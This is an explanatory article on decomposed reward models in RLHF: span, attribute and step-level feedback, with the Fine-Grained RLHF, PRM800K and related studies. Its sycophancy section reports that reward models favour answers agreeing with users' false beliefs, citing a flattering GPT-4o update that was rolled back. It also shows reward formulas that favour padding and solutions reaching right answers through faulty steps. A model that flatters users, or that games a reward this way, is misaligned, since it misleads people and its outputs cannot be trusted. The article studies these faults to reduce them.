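# Decomposed reward models: splitting human feedback into separate judgements, and what it costs

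## What a single preference leaves out

Developers train a reward model on human or AI judgements so that it can score a language model's outputs during training. Most reward models learn from holistic preferences, in which a labeller (a person paid to judge outputs) reads two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best without giving reasons. A decomposed reward model learns from several narrower judgements and gives a separate score for each, perhaps one for factual accuracy and one for completeness. A formula called the aggregation rule then combines these scores into one number. Narrower judgements take more work to collect, so the case for them depends on what a holistic preference leaves out and how much that matters.

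### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reward models of this kind come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample new answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

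RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also tune models on example answers and run reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. They use RLHF for qualities that can't be checked automatically. Comparing answers suits these qualities because, as Lambert observes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

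The second step rests on a statistical model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden strength and sets the chance that answer A beats answer B equal to A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

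The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair in the data, training reduces the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer already scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower, which leads to a larger correction.

In the third step, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal result, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the total is one. Here r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Any quality that tends to accompany a high reward therefore becomes more common, whether or not anyone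 meant to reward it.

### Two answers, one verdict

In an invented example, a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, how to reheat it and whether it freezes well. Answer A gives a correct storage time and little else. Answer B covers all three questions in a friendly way, but its storage time is dangerously long. The scores below, out of 5, are illustrative.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Tone |
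|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer B | 2 | 5 | 5 |

A labeller reports that B is better. They may have given the three qualities equal weight, in which case B wins by an average of 4 to 3.3. They may have cared only about tone. Or they may have put accuracy first but missed B's mistake, so that B looked like a 5 on all three qualities. In each case the record is the same, and the reward model learns to score B higher even though its advice could make someone ill.

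Suppose the labeller's overall judgement is a weighted average of the three scores, with weights that add up to 1. B wins whenever three times the weight on accuracy is less than three times the weight on completeness plus twice the weight on tone. That condition holds for 70% of all possible weightings, including one that puts 45% on accuracy, 45% on completeness and 10% on tone. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), on robots that learn from people's choices, gives the general result that a noiseless comparison yields one inequality on the hidden weights, and every weighting that satisfies it remains possible.

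Each further comparison adds another inequality, so a large dataset can in principle narrow down the weights. But real datasets pool many labellers, whose weights differ. Writing the inequalities also requires scores for accuracy, completeness and tone, which holistic data does not contain, so the reward model has to learn both the qualities and their weights from raw text.

A comparison without ties has two outcomes, so each label carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It carries less when the outcome is predictable. If every weighting in the rice example were equally likely beforehand, the verdict for B would rule out 30% of them, which is worth about half a bit. Some schemes also let labellers declare a tie, an option that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), another textbook, describes. With three outcomes,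 the maximum rises to about 1.6 bits.

A set of k yes-or-no judgements can carry at most k bits. Asking separately whether B is more accurate, more complete and better in tone allows eight patterns of reply, or three bits. The judgements carry this maximum only if they vary independently. When two evenly balanced judgements match 90% of the time, the second adds just under half a bit to the first, and when they always match it adds nothing. The halo effect, the tendency of an overall impression to colour judgements of particular qualities, can make the judgements agree and so remove much of the benefit of collecting them separately.

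Some information is lost after collection. In Anthropic's early RLHF work, labellers rated how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that training reduced their ratings to a binary signal. Information is also lost when labellers split almost evenly on a pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that such a split may mean either that the answers are close or that the labellers failed to examine them properly. A Bradley-Terry fit cannot distinguish the two cases, and the fitted reward can even reverse the ranking that careful thought would give. The paper advises particular suspicion of even splits on safety-relevant pairs, where the flaw may be hard to see. Asking specifically about accuracy at least directs labellers' attention to it.

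### When labellers disagree

Researchers usually judge the quality of preference data by agreement, the share of cases in which two labellers give the same judgement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to summaries, labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 72.6% for its training labellers. Agreement was lower in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), but random guessing would also have scored lower there, at 25% rather than the 50% expected in a two-way comparison. The researchers agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries.

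Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance means random guessing, 72% agreement on a two-way choice gives a kappa of 0.44, and the 38% and 46% become 0.17 and 0.28. Standard kappa instead estimates chance from how often each labeller uses each label, which makes a large difference when one label is rare. For example, two labellers who each mark a random 95% of answers harmless will agree about 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

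Agreement also varies with the question annotators are asked. The annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% of the time on which was less harmful, though part of that gap may come from the answers they compared. "Helpful" is the broader word, so it leaves annotators more room to weigh an answer's qualities differently.

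A holistic preference doesn't record the labeller's reasons, so the data don't show why labellers disagree. If one labeller picks the accurate rice answer and another picks the friendly one, the second may have missed the error, or seen it and cared less. These two causes need different remedies. A majority vote removes some careless errors. In the summarisation work, for example, taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But voting doesn't remove a leaning that most labellers share.

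### Agreeing with the user

The best-documented leaning of this sort is towards answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to endorse or flatter a user's views at the expense of the truth, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in human preference data. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of a dataset that Anthropic had published. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs, and they coded each result as −1, 0 or +1. A logistic regression then predicted the labeller's choice:

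P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is a feature and each α is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the difference in score written as a weighted sum of named features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. A preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

No single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not first in every version of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. When an answer could not be both truthful and agreeable, its single score therefore depended on a trade-off between the two that nobody had chosen.

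The regression recovered reasons from holistic data after the fact, but this does not fully replace collecting separate judgements. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) attempts something similar, deriving written principles from existing preferences so that people can inspect them for bias. Both methods produce averages over a dataset, which cannot show why a given labeller chose a given answer. Features that often occur together are also hard to separate. Sharma and colleagues used separate features for beliefs the user stated and beliefs the user implied, but reported only their combined effect because the two were so entangled.

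"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the preference model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the sycophantic answer usually scored lower, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. Each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, which made this a stress test. Crowd-workers without internet access also mostly chose the truthful answer, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

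The effect of optimisation on this flaw is less clear. Using the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of several answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that the researchers measured. Two kinds increased during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must also have contributed. The most suggestive result for decomposition is that the same preference model selected less sycophantic responses when the researchers put a user's request for truthful answers before the dialogue. It seems that the preference model could already distinguish truthful from agreeable answers, at least in part, but did not use that ability enough when judging which answer was better in general.

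Shapira and colleagues find the same bias in newer, public reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. When they chose the highest-scoring reply from larger sets of candidates, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, as their theory predicts. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief, which requires a separate judgement of whether it agrees. They derive the right size of the penalty but do not train a model with it.

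OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Preventing such flattery is the main safety reason for wanting separate judgements. A developer who has a separate accuracy score can see when a pleasant answer is false, and can decide how much pleasantness should count. Separate scores don't make up for labellers' ignorance, however, because a labeller who believes a persuasive falsehood will rate it highly for accuracy too.

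### Ways to split a judgement

Developers can split feedback by attribute, a general quality such as accuracy that labellers score on every answer. In the rice example, this produces the table of scores above. They can also split it by span, a marked stretch of text. In the same example, the labeller would highlight the sentence with the wrong storage time but not the sound advice on reheating.

Splitting by step suits mathematics and other work done in stages. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores the whole solution, usually by its final answer. The last option is to split by rule or criterion. A rule, such as "do not state a guess as fact", applies across many prompts. A criterion is a single checkable statement about an answer, such as "gives a safe storage time for cooked rice", which a labeller marks as met or not met. A rubric is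 a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt. A language model, called a model judge, often applies the rubric in place of a labeller.

Many systems combine these ways of splitting feedback. A labeller can mark a span and name the type of error in it, which splits the feedback by both place and attribute. A rubric can group its criteria under accuracy and completeness. Lambert says that feedback on small pieces of text gives a richer signal but requires a more complicated data collection setup.

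## Marking errors by type and place in long answers

A long answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. In ordinary RLHF the reward arrives only at the last token (a word or piece of a word), so the training algorithm has to infer from many examples which earlier words contributed to it. Reward models also have more trouble with long answers. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for such models, found that those with high overall scores fell well behind on long answers, and that an error's position affected different models differently.

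In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) proposed Fine-Grained RLHF, which uses a separate reward model for each kind of error and gives rewards during the answer as well as at the end.

### Where the reward arrives

The first experiment changed only the timing of the reward. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and an existing classifier called Perspective scored the toxicity from 0 to 1. The holistic version gave one reward for the whole continuation, equal to one minus its toxicity. The sentence version gave a reward for each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text including it. If a second sentence raises toxicity from 0.1 to 0.6, that sentence gets −0.5. The sentence rewards for a continuation add up to the holistic reward,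 apart from a constant, so any difference in results comes from the timing.

The researchers sampled four continuations per prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. This score averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training on the holistic reward and 0.081 after training on the sentence rewards. The sentence rewards also kept the text more fluent than the holistic reward did. However, the continuations were at most 48 tokens long. Perspective also supplied both the reward and the test score, so some of the gain may reflect quirks of the classifier.

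Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, find a similar effect in much longer texts. They trained models to write research reports, using a model judge to score each paragraph for relevance, coherence and fit with the outline. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model, scored 33.4 out of 100 on a benchmark when trained with a single reward for the whole report, 34.2 when the paragraph scores were added together, and 35.6 when each paragraph received its own score. They argue that with a shared total, the scores of weak paragraphs affect the correction for a good one. Dividing each report into six segments worked better than using two or ten. The same model judge supplied both the rewards and the benchmark scores, but human readers ranked the methods in the same order.

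### Three kinds of error

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues used questions from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions, together with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. They fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer the remaining questions. Labellers then marked the errors in one answer per question.

| Type of error | Unit of text | Agreement between two labellers | Weight in the reward |
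|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 0.3 |

The choice of units depended on how well labellers agreed. When two people marked the same 300 answers, they seldom chose exactly the same boundaries, but they usually agreed on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. The percentages somewhat overstate agreement because they include matches that would occur by chance. Labellers judged 75% of answers incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. Wu and colleagues report that labellers agreed more on each type of error than on overall preferences, but they publish no agreement figure for the preferences.

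Labellers could not mark the same words as both irrelevant and false. They looked for irrelevance first and checked facts only in the text that remained. If information was missing, they marked the sentences in the passage that contained it, and at the end they rewrote the answer to fix every error. Checking relevance first spared labellers from fact-checking text that should be removed anyway, but it hid some falsehoods. If an answer about storing rice included a false claim about the history of fridges, labellers would mark it only as irrelevant. Factual errors made up 24% of the marked spans, which excludes any false claims marked as irrelevant.

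Wu and colleagues gave about 70 prospective labellers a five-question qualification task, and 15 passed. The researchers kept checking the labellers' work and sent them comments. Labellers earned $1.50 per question, plus $0.30 when there were three or more passages to read, for an average of $1.65 per question and $16.50 an hour. They also saw a human-written reference answer, so that they would read each ambiguous question the same way as ASQA's writers. Wu and colleagues say that the method doesn't need reference answers in practice, but their agreement figures and timings come from labellers who had them.

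### From marks to rewards

Each type of error has its own reward model. The relevance model takes the question and the answer as input and scores each part of a sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The factuality model scores whole sentences in the same way, and its input also includes the passages.

The completeness model gives the whole answer one score and is trained on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers made these pairs without having labellers compare answers for completeness. They matched each labeller's rewrite to the passage sentences it drew on, sampled four new answers from the language model, and scored each by the share of those sentences it covered. Ranking the answers by this score produced 6,821 pairs.

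The reward at each token is then

reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness − β × log(P_new / P_start)

Each score is zero except at the last token of its unit of text. The last term penalises drift from the starting model. P_new and P_start are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to the token.

The paper illustrates this with an answer about whether water boils faster at high altitude. The first sentence wrongly states that water takes longer to boil there, and receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second correctly states that water boils at a lower temperature there, and receives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Completeness adds 0.3. These separate rewards let the training algorithm distinguish the bad sentence from the good one, whereas the holistic reward in the same illustration is a single −0.35.

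The total is +0.9, even though the answer is wrong. The formula gives both sentences the same weight, although the first contains the answer. It also favours longer answers, because every extra sentence that passes both checks adds at least 0.8. Even an irrelevant sentence adds a net 0.2 if it has no commas or semicolons and the factuality model passes it. That model had no training labels for sentences whose only fault was irrelevance, so its scores for them are extrapolations. Training lengthened the answers by only about 5%, so this incentive did little harm here, but it could matter more with a stronger optimiser or a weaker relevance model.

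Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight at 0.5, tried values from 0 to 0.5 for relevance and completeness, and chose a setting at which all three rewards rose during training. The weights don't directly measure importance, because the completeness score is given once per answer and is not limited to ±1. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average answer length from 75 to 110 and the share of sentences predicted to be factual from 76% to 86%, but lowered the share of text predicted to be relevant from 64% to 43%. A weighted sum is only one way to combine the rewards.

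### Results against ordinary preferences

The same labellers also gave overall preferences on the same questions, and the researchers used these to build a holistic reward model and train a second model with it. Labellers then compared the two models' answers to 200 test questions. They rated the answer from Fine-Grained RLHF better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, and called the other 45% ties. Excluding ties, that is 61 wins and 49 losses. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance nearly 30% of the time, so the experiment doesn't establish an overall advantage.

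The evidence on particular qualities is stronger. Fine-Grained RLHF's answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, a gap that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. They also contained fewer factual errors and less irrelevant or repetitive text. Training on preferences reduced factual errors too, but it made the answers more irrelevant and repetitive than before. These tests used the same definitions of error as the training data, which favours the method trained on them. The overall comparison favours the preference model, since only that model was trained on overall judgements.

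The researchers also removed one reward model at a time. In the table below, relevance and factuality are the shares of text in which the reward models predicted no error, and completeness is the average score.

| Reward models used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
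| No relevance model | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factuality model | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness model | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the language model copied long stretches of the passages, which made its answers very complete but hard to use. Relevance and completeness conflict because the easiest way to avoid omissions is to include everything, relevant or not. Without the factuality model, the language model gave short, direct answers with little support. When asked what it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a wrecked cruise ship, it answered about $2 billion, which the passage gives as the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation. Removing the completeness model did the least damage.

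The reward models were only moderately accurate. The relevance model classified 69.6% of sentence parts correctly, and the factuality model 77.8% of sentences. When comparing pairs of answers, the completeness model was right 70.9% of the time and the holistic preference model 57.2%. Wu and colleagues take the gap between these two as support for their view that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific fault.

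The two figures come from different tasks, though. The completeness pairs came from a formula that measures overlap with the passages, while the preference pairs came from people weighing every fault they could find. A consistent formula is probably easier to learn than human choices, whether the question is narrow or broad. A fairer test would have asked labellers which of two answers was more complete. Fine-Grained RLHF was also compared with a weak baseline, since the holistic model scored 57.2% and guessing would have scored 50%. The holistic model had to choose between answers that all came from the same small language model and may have differed very little.

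### Whether the two kinds of feedback cost the same

Wu and colleagues say that their fine-grained feedback costs no more than holistic preferences, because both tasks took about six minutes and $1.65 per question. But in those six minutes, a labeller in the fine-grained task marked and rewrote one answer, while a labeller in the preference task read four answers and judged all six pairs, at about one minute per comparison.

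Six comparisons among four answers overlap, so they carry less information than six independent comparisons could. A consistent labeller who declares no ties picks one of 24 possible rankings, which carries at most 4.6 bits. The marks on one answer supplied about five yes-or-no labels for parts of sentences and nearly two for whole sentences, as well as the material for the completeness pairs. The experiment therefore compared two datasets that cost about the same to label and held roughly similar amounts of information, which makes it a reasonable test of how to spend a fixed labelling budget.

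The $1.65 price doesn't show that marking an answer costs the same as comparing two. A developer who collected only one comparison per question would presumably pay less than $1.65, but more than a sixth of it, because the labeller would still have to read the passages. The price also excludes the work of defining the error types, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge takes considerable effort for each new task.

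### Liked and disliked spans

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed the two kinds of feedback on the same amount of text. Their labellers read a document, a demanding question about it and two long answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters. The documents were restaurant and business reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers.

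The researchers drew their categories from labellers' comments. In a pilot, three labellers highlighted whatever they liked or disliked in 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers sorted these comments into recurring themes, which gave 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one. The reasons for disliking include factual errors, misrepresenting the source, offering too many options at once and copying the source without adding insight. In the main study, four new labellers highlighted spans, ticked the reasons that applied and then chose the better answer. The instructions encouraged overlapping marks, so that a labeller could like what a passage said but dislike how it was written. Wu and colleagues' rule against overlap would lose this detail.

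The resulting dataset covers 277 answers, with 1,303 disliked spans, 145 liked spans and 5,520 ticked reasons. The average span is about 80 words long, so labellers often marked something closer to a paragraph than a phrase.

After the researchers removed outliers, the full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 36 seconds (9%) longer than the 419 seconds for choosing the better answer alone. The average labeller marked about ten spans and ticked about 40 reasons per pair, which would be more than one tick per second if all the marking happened in the extra 36 seconds. Marking must therefore have changed how labellers compared the answers. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that labellers already have to find and weigh the faults to choose, so writing them down adds little time. This seems plausible for long answers to hard questions, but people comparing short answers may decide quickly,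 and marking could then add proportionally more.

All four labellers worked on a shared set of 100 items. They agreed moderately on overall preferences (kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on exact spans and reasons. The researchers don't count these differences as real disagreement. Nobody had to mark every fault, so a labeller might accept a colleague's mark without having made it.

Wu and colleagues' data give this some support, since their labellers agreed poorly on boundaries but well on whole sentences. But CH-Wang and colleagues report no sentence-level figure, and they didn't ask labellers to review one another's marks. Either check would help to separate differences in taste from arbitrary highlighting. The distinction matters when training a span-level reward model on such data, because unmarked text may be good, or the labeller may just have passed over it.

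CH-Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by not training a reward model. Llama rewrote each answer one disliked span at a time, from left to right, using the labeller's reasons for disliking it. Each pair of neighbouring versions became a preference pair with the later version marked as better, though no person checked that it was. The researchers then tuned Llama on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods, which need no reward model. Although labellers judged individual spans, the model learned from comparisons of whole answers. *Text2Grad*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, instead matches each phrase of a written critique to the words it concerns and assigns rewards directly to those words.

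Human judges compared the resulting models on 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted the 263 verdicts into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

| Training data | Elo from human judges | Difference from the best model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Final rewrites as examples to imitate | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Ordinary preferences | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
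| Original answer against first edit | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original answer against final rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Single edits, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All 1,303 single edits | 1634 | best model |

The best model leads ordinary preferences by 169 points, so it should win about 73% of comparisons between them, with an interval from 51% to 81%. A model judge that compared answers to 138 prompts found a larger gap with a narrower interval, so the advantage is probably real. The human judgements don't establish the order of the last four methods, and they give no clear sign that learning from each edit separately works better than comparing the original answer with the finished rewrite.

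The experiment also lacks a version in which Llama rewrites its answers without human marks. Some of the gain may come from the rewriting itself, regardless of who finds the faults. Training the model to imitate the final rewrites didn't help at all, which suggests that it learned from the contrast between the worse and better versions.

The small dataset limits what the comparison can establish. It had only 277 ordinary preference pairs for training, whereas Wu and colleagues had almost 15,000. With so few labels, asking people what is wrong with an answer and having the model fix it seems to teach the model more than asking which answer is better. Preferences might do as well with thousands more pairs, which would still be a modest number for a large developer.

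The size of the model also matters, because the method depends on a model that makes errors people can see and can fix them once someone points them out. Llama 3.1 8B evidently did both on these documents. A much stronger model may make fewer visible errors for labellers to mark, and CH-Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether the method would improve one.

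## Judging each step of a solution

An answer about storing rice can still be useful with one bad sentence, but one wrong step usually ruins a mathematical solution because later steps rely on it. Labellers therefore have a clear task, which is to find the first wrong step. A program can check a solution more cheaply by comparing its final answer with the known one, so the case for process reward models depends on what judging the steps adds to that check.

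### Right answers from wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on every step (process feedback) with feedback on the final answer alone (outcome feedback), using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model and GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. It measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model got wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contained at least one wrong step. In one such solution, the model correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but wrote in one of its steps that "there are 2 days in a day".

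One version of the model learned only from whether its final answers were right. Another learned by imitating full solutions written by people, which counts as process feedback because the solutions cover every step. For each problem, the researchers sampled 96 solutions and chose one, either by majority vote on the final answer or with the help of one of two reward models. The outcome reward model predicted whether the final answer would be right, and the process reward model predicted whether the steps so far were right.

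| What the language model learned from | How one solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

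The low end of each range counts only errors that both labellers marked, and the high end counts errors that either marked. The two kinds of feedback produced similar final answers, but the model trained on final answers alone reached more of them through faulty steps.

The choice of reward model made little difference. The outcome reward model's predictions matched the labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, so a model trained on outcomes learns to judge steps anyway. They warn that this may apply only to maths, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. Their process reward model also started from the outcome model's parameters and was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions, so the comparison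 shows little about what a larger set of step labels could do.

Each labeller saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a test that required three correct verdicts out of four. The researchers later dropped four who agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time.

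The remaining labellers agreed 92% of the time on the first wrong step in the training data, with a kappa of 0.915. On solutions whose final answer was right, they agreed 87% of the time on whether every step was correct, but the kappa was only 0.34 because they passed most of these solutions and would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. In these solutions, labellers had no wrong answer to show that there was a mistake to find, and the mistakes were subtler. Checking only the final answer misses these mistakes, so step labels were least reliable on the solutions where they had the most to add.

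### How OpenAI built PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more step labels on harder problems. They used MATH, a set of competition problems, and had a version of GPT-4 write the solutions. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Labellers could label a step positive, neutral or negative. The instructions define a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. The paper also describes neutral as a label for ambiguous cases, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. This let the researchers decide later whether to count such steps as good or bad. Labellers saw the correct final answer, which helped them notice their own misunderstandings. They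 did not see a worked solution, because it might have biased them towards one method.

Labellers worked in two phases. In the first, they judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step. Many solutions went through long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress, and labellers spent much of their time on repetitive alternatives. This phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

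In the second phase, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule partly to keep the comparison with outcome feedback fair. For a wrong solution, both kinds of feedback show that there is an error, and the step labels add only the location of the first one. Lightman and colleagues also argue that the rule keeps the labelling effort similar, because without an answer key, a labeller has to look for the first mistake anyway to judge whether a solution is right.

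The second phase ran in ten rounds. In each round, the current process reward model ranked newly sampled solutions, and labellers received the highest-ranked ones with wrong final answers. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so labelling one should improve the model more than labelling an obviously wrong one. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on the new labels. In the second phase, 13% of solutions ended in the right answer, compared with 85% in the first. Even so, 74% of the steps that labellers judged in the second phase were correct, because most solutions start with correct steps.

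The researchers couldn't afford to test this selection method with human labellers, so they simulated it, using their largest process reward model to label data for smaller ones. They estimated that selecting convincing failures made each label about 2.6 times as useful as selecting solutions at random. Retraining between rounds gave no benefit in the simulation and made the process unstable, for reasons they couldn't identify.

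Before joining the second phase, each labeller had to judge 30 solutions that the researchers had already labelled, and match their labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more of these test problems at random into each round. They removed labellers whose work declined too much and wrote teaching material based on common mistakes.

Labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The researchers discarded about a quarter of the labels, those from quality checks and those on steps where a labeller couldn't complete the task, which left about 800,000 for training the reward model. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the two groups, so the total discarded doesn't show how often labellers got stuck.

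### Choosing among many solutions

Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models by best-of-N selection. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks the final answer. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process model's lead over both grew as N increased. The process model also did best on recent exams that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, where each method chose from 100 solutions.

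| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome model learned from 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large as PRM800K, while the process model learned mostly from convincing solutions with wrong answers. Some of the outcome model's labels were also false, because answer checking marked a solution as correct even when bad reasoning happened to reach the right answer.

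To remove these differences, the researchers trained small reward models on identical solutions and had the large process reward model label them. Step labels beat outcome labels at every dataset size. Outcome labels worked better when a solution counted as correct only if the large model passed every step, rather than if its final answer was right. False labels therefore explain part of the outcome model's weakness, but not all of it, since step labels still did better. This is good evidence that step labels carry more useful information per solution. The advantage may be smaller with human labels, because a model's verdicts are probably more regular than people's and so easier for another model to learn.

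The results seem to conflict with those of Uesato and colleagues, who found little difference in final answers between process and outcome feedback. Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict to the amount of feedback used. In their simulation, a small amount of process feedback performed about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. Lightman and colleagues never used their reward model to train the language model, so their results apply to choosing among solutions, not to learning to write better ones.

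### Turning step scores into a solution score

Selection needs a single score per solution, so Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The alternative is to take the minimum, so that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. In an invented example with five steps, the two rules make different choices:

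| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Solution B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The product of the step scores ranks B higher, because A's five small doubts together lower the result more than B's one larger doubt. The minimum score ranks A higher, because none of A's steps is as doubtful as B's third. The product also penalises longer solutions. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.60, while five give 0.77, so a solution that spells out its reasoning can score lower than one that skips lines.

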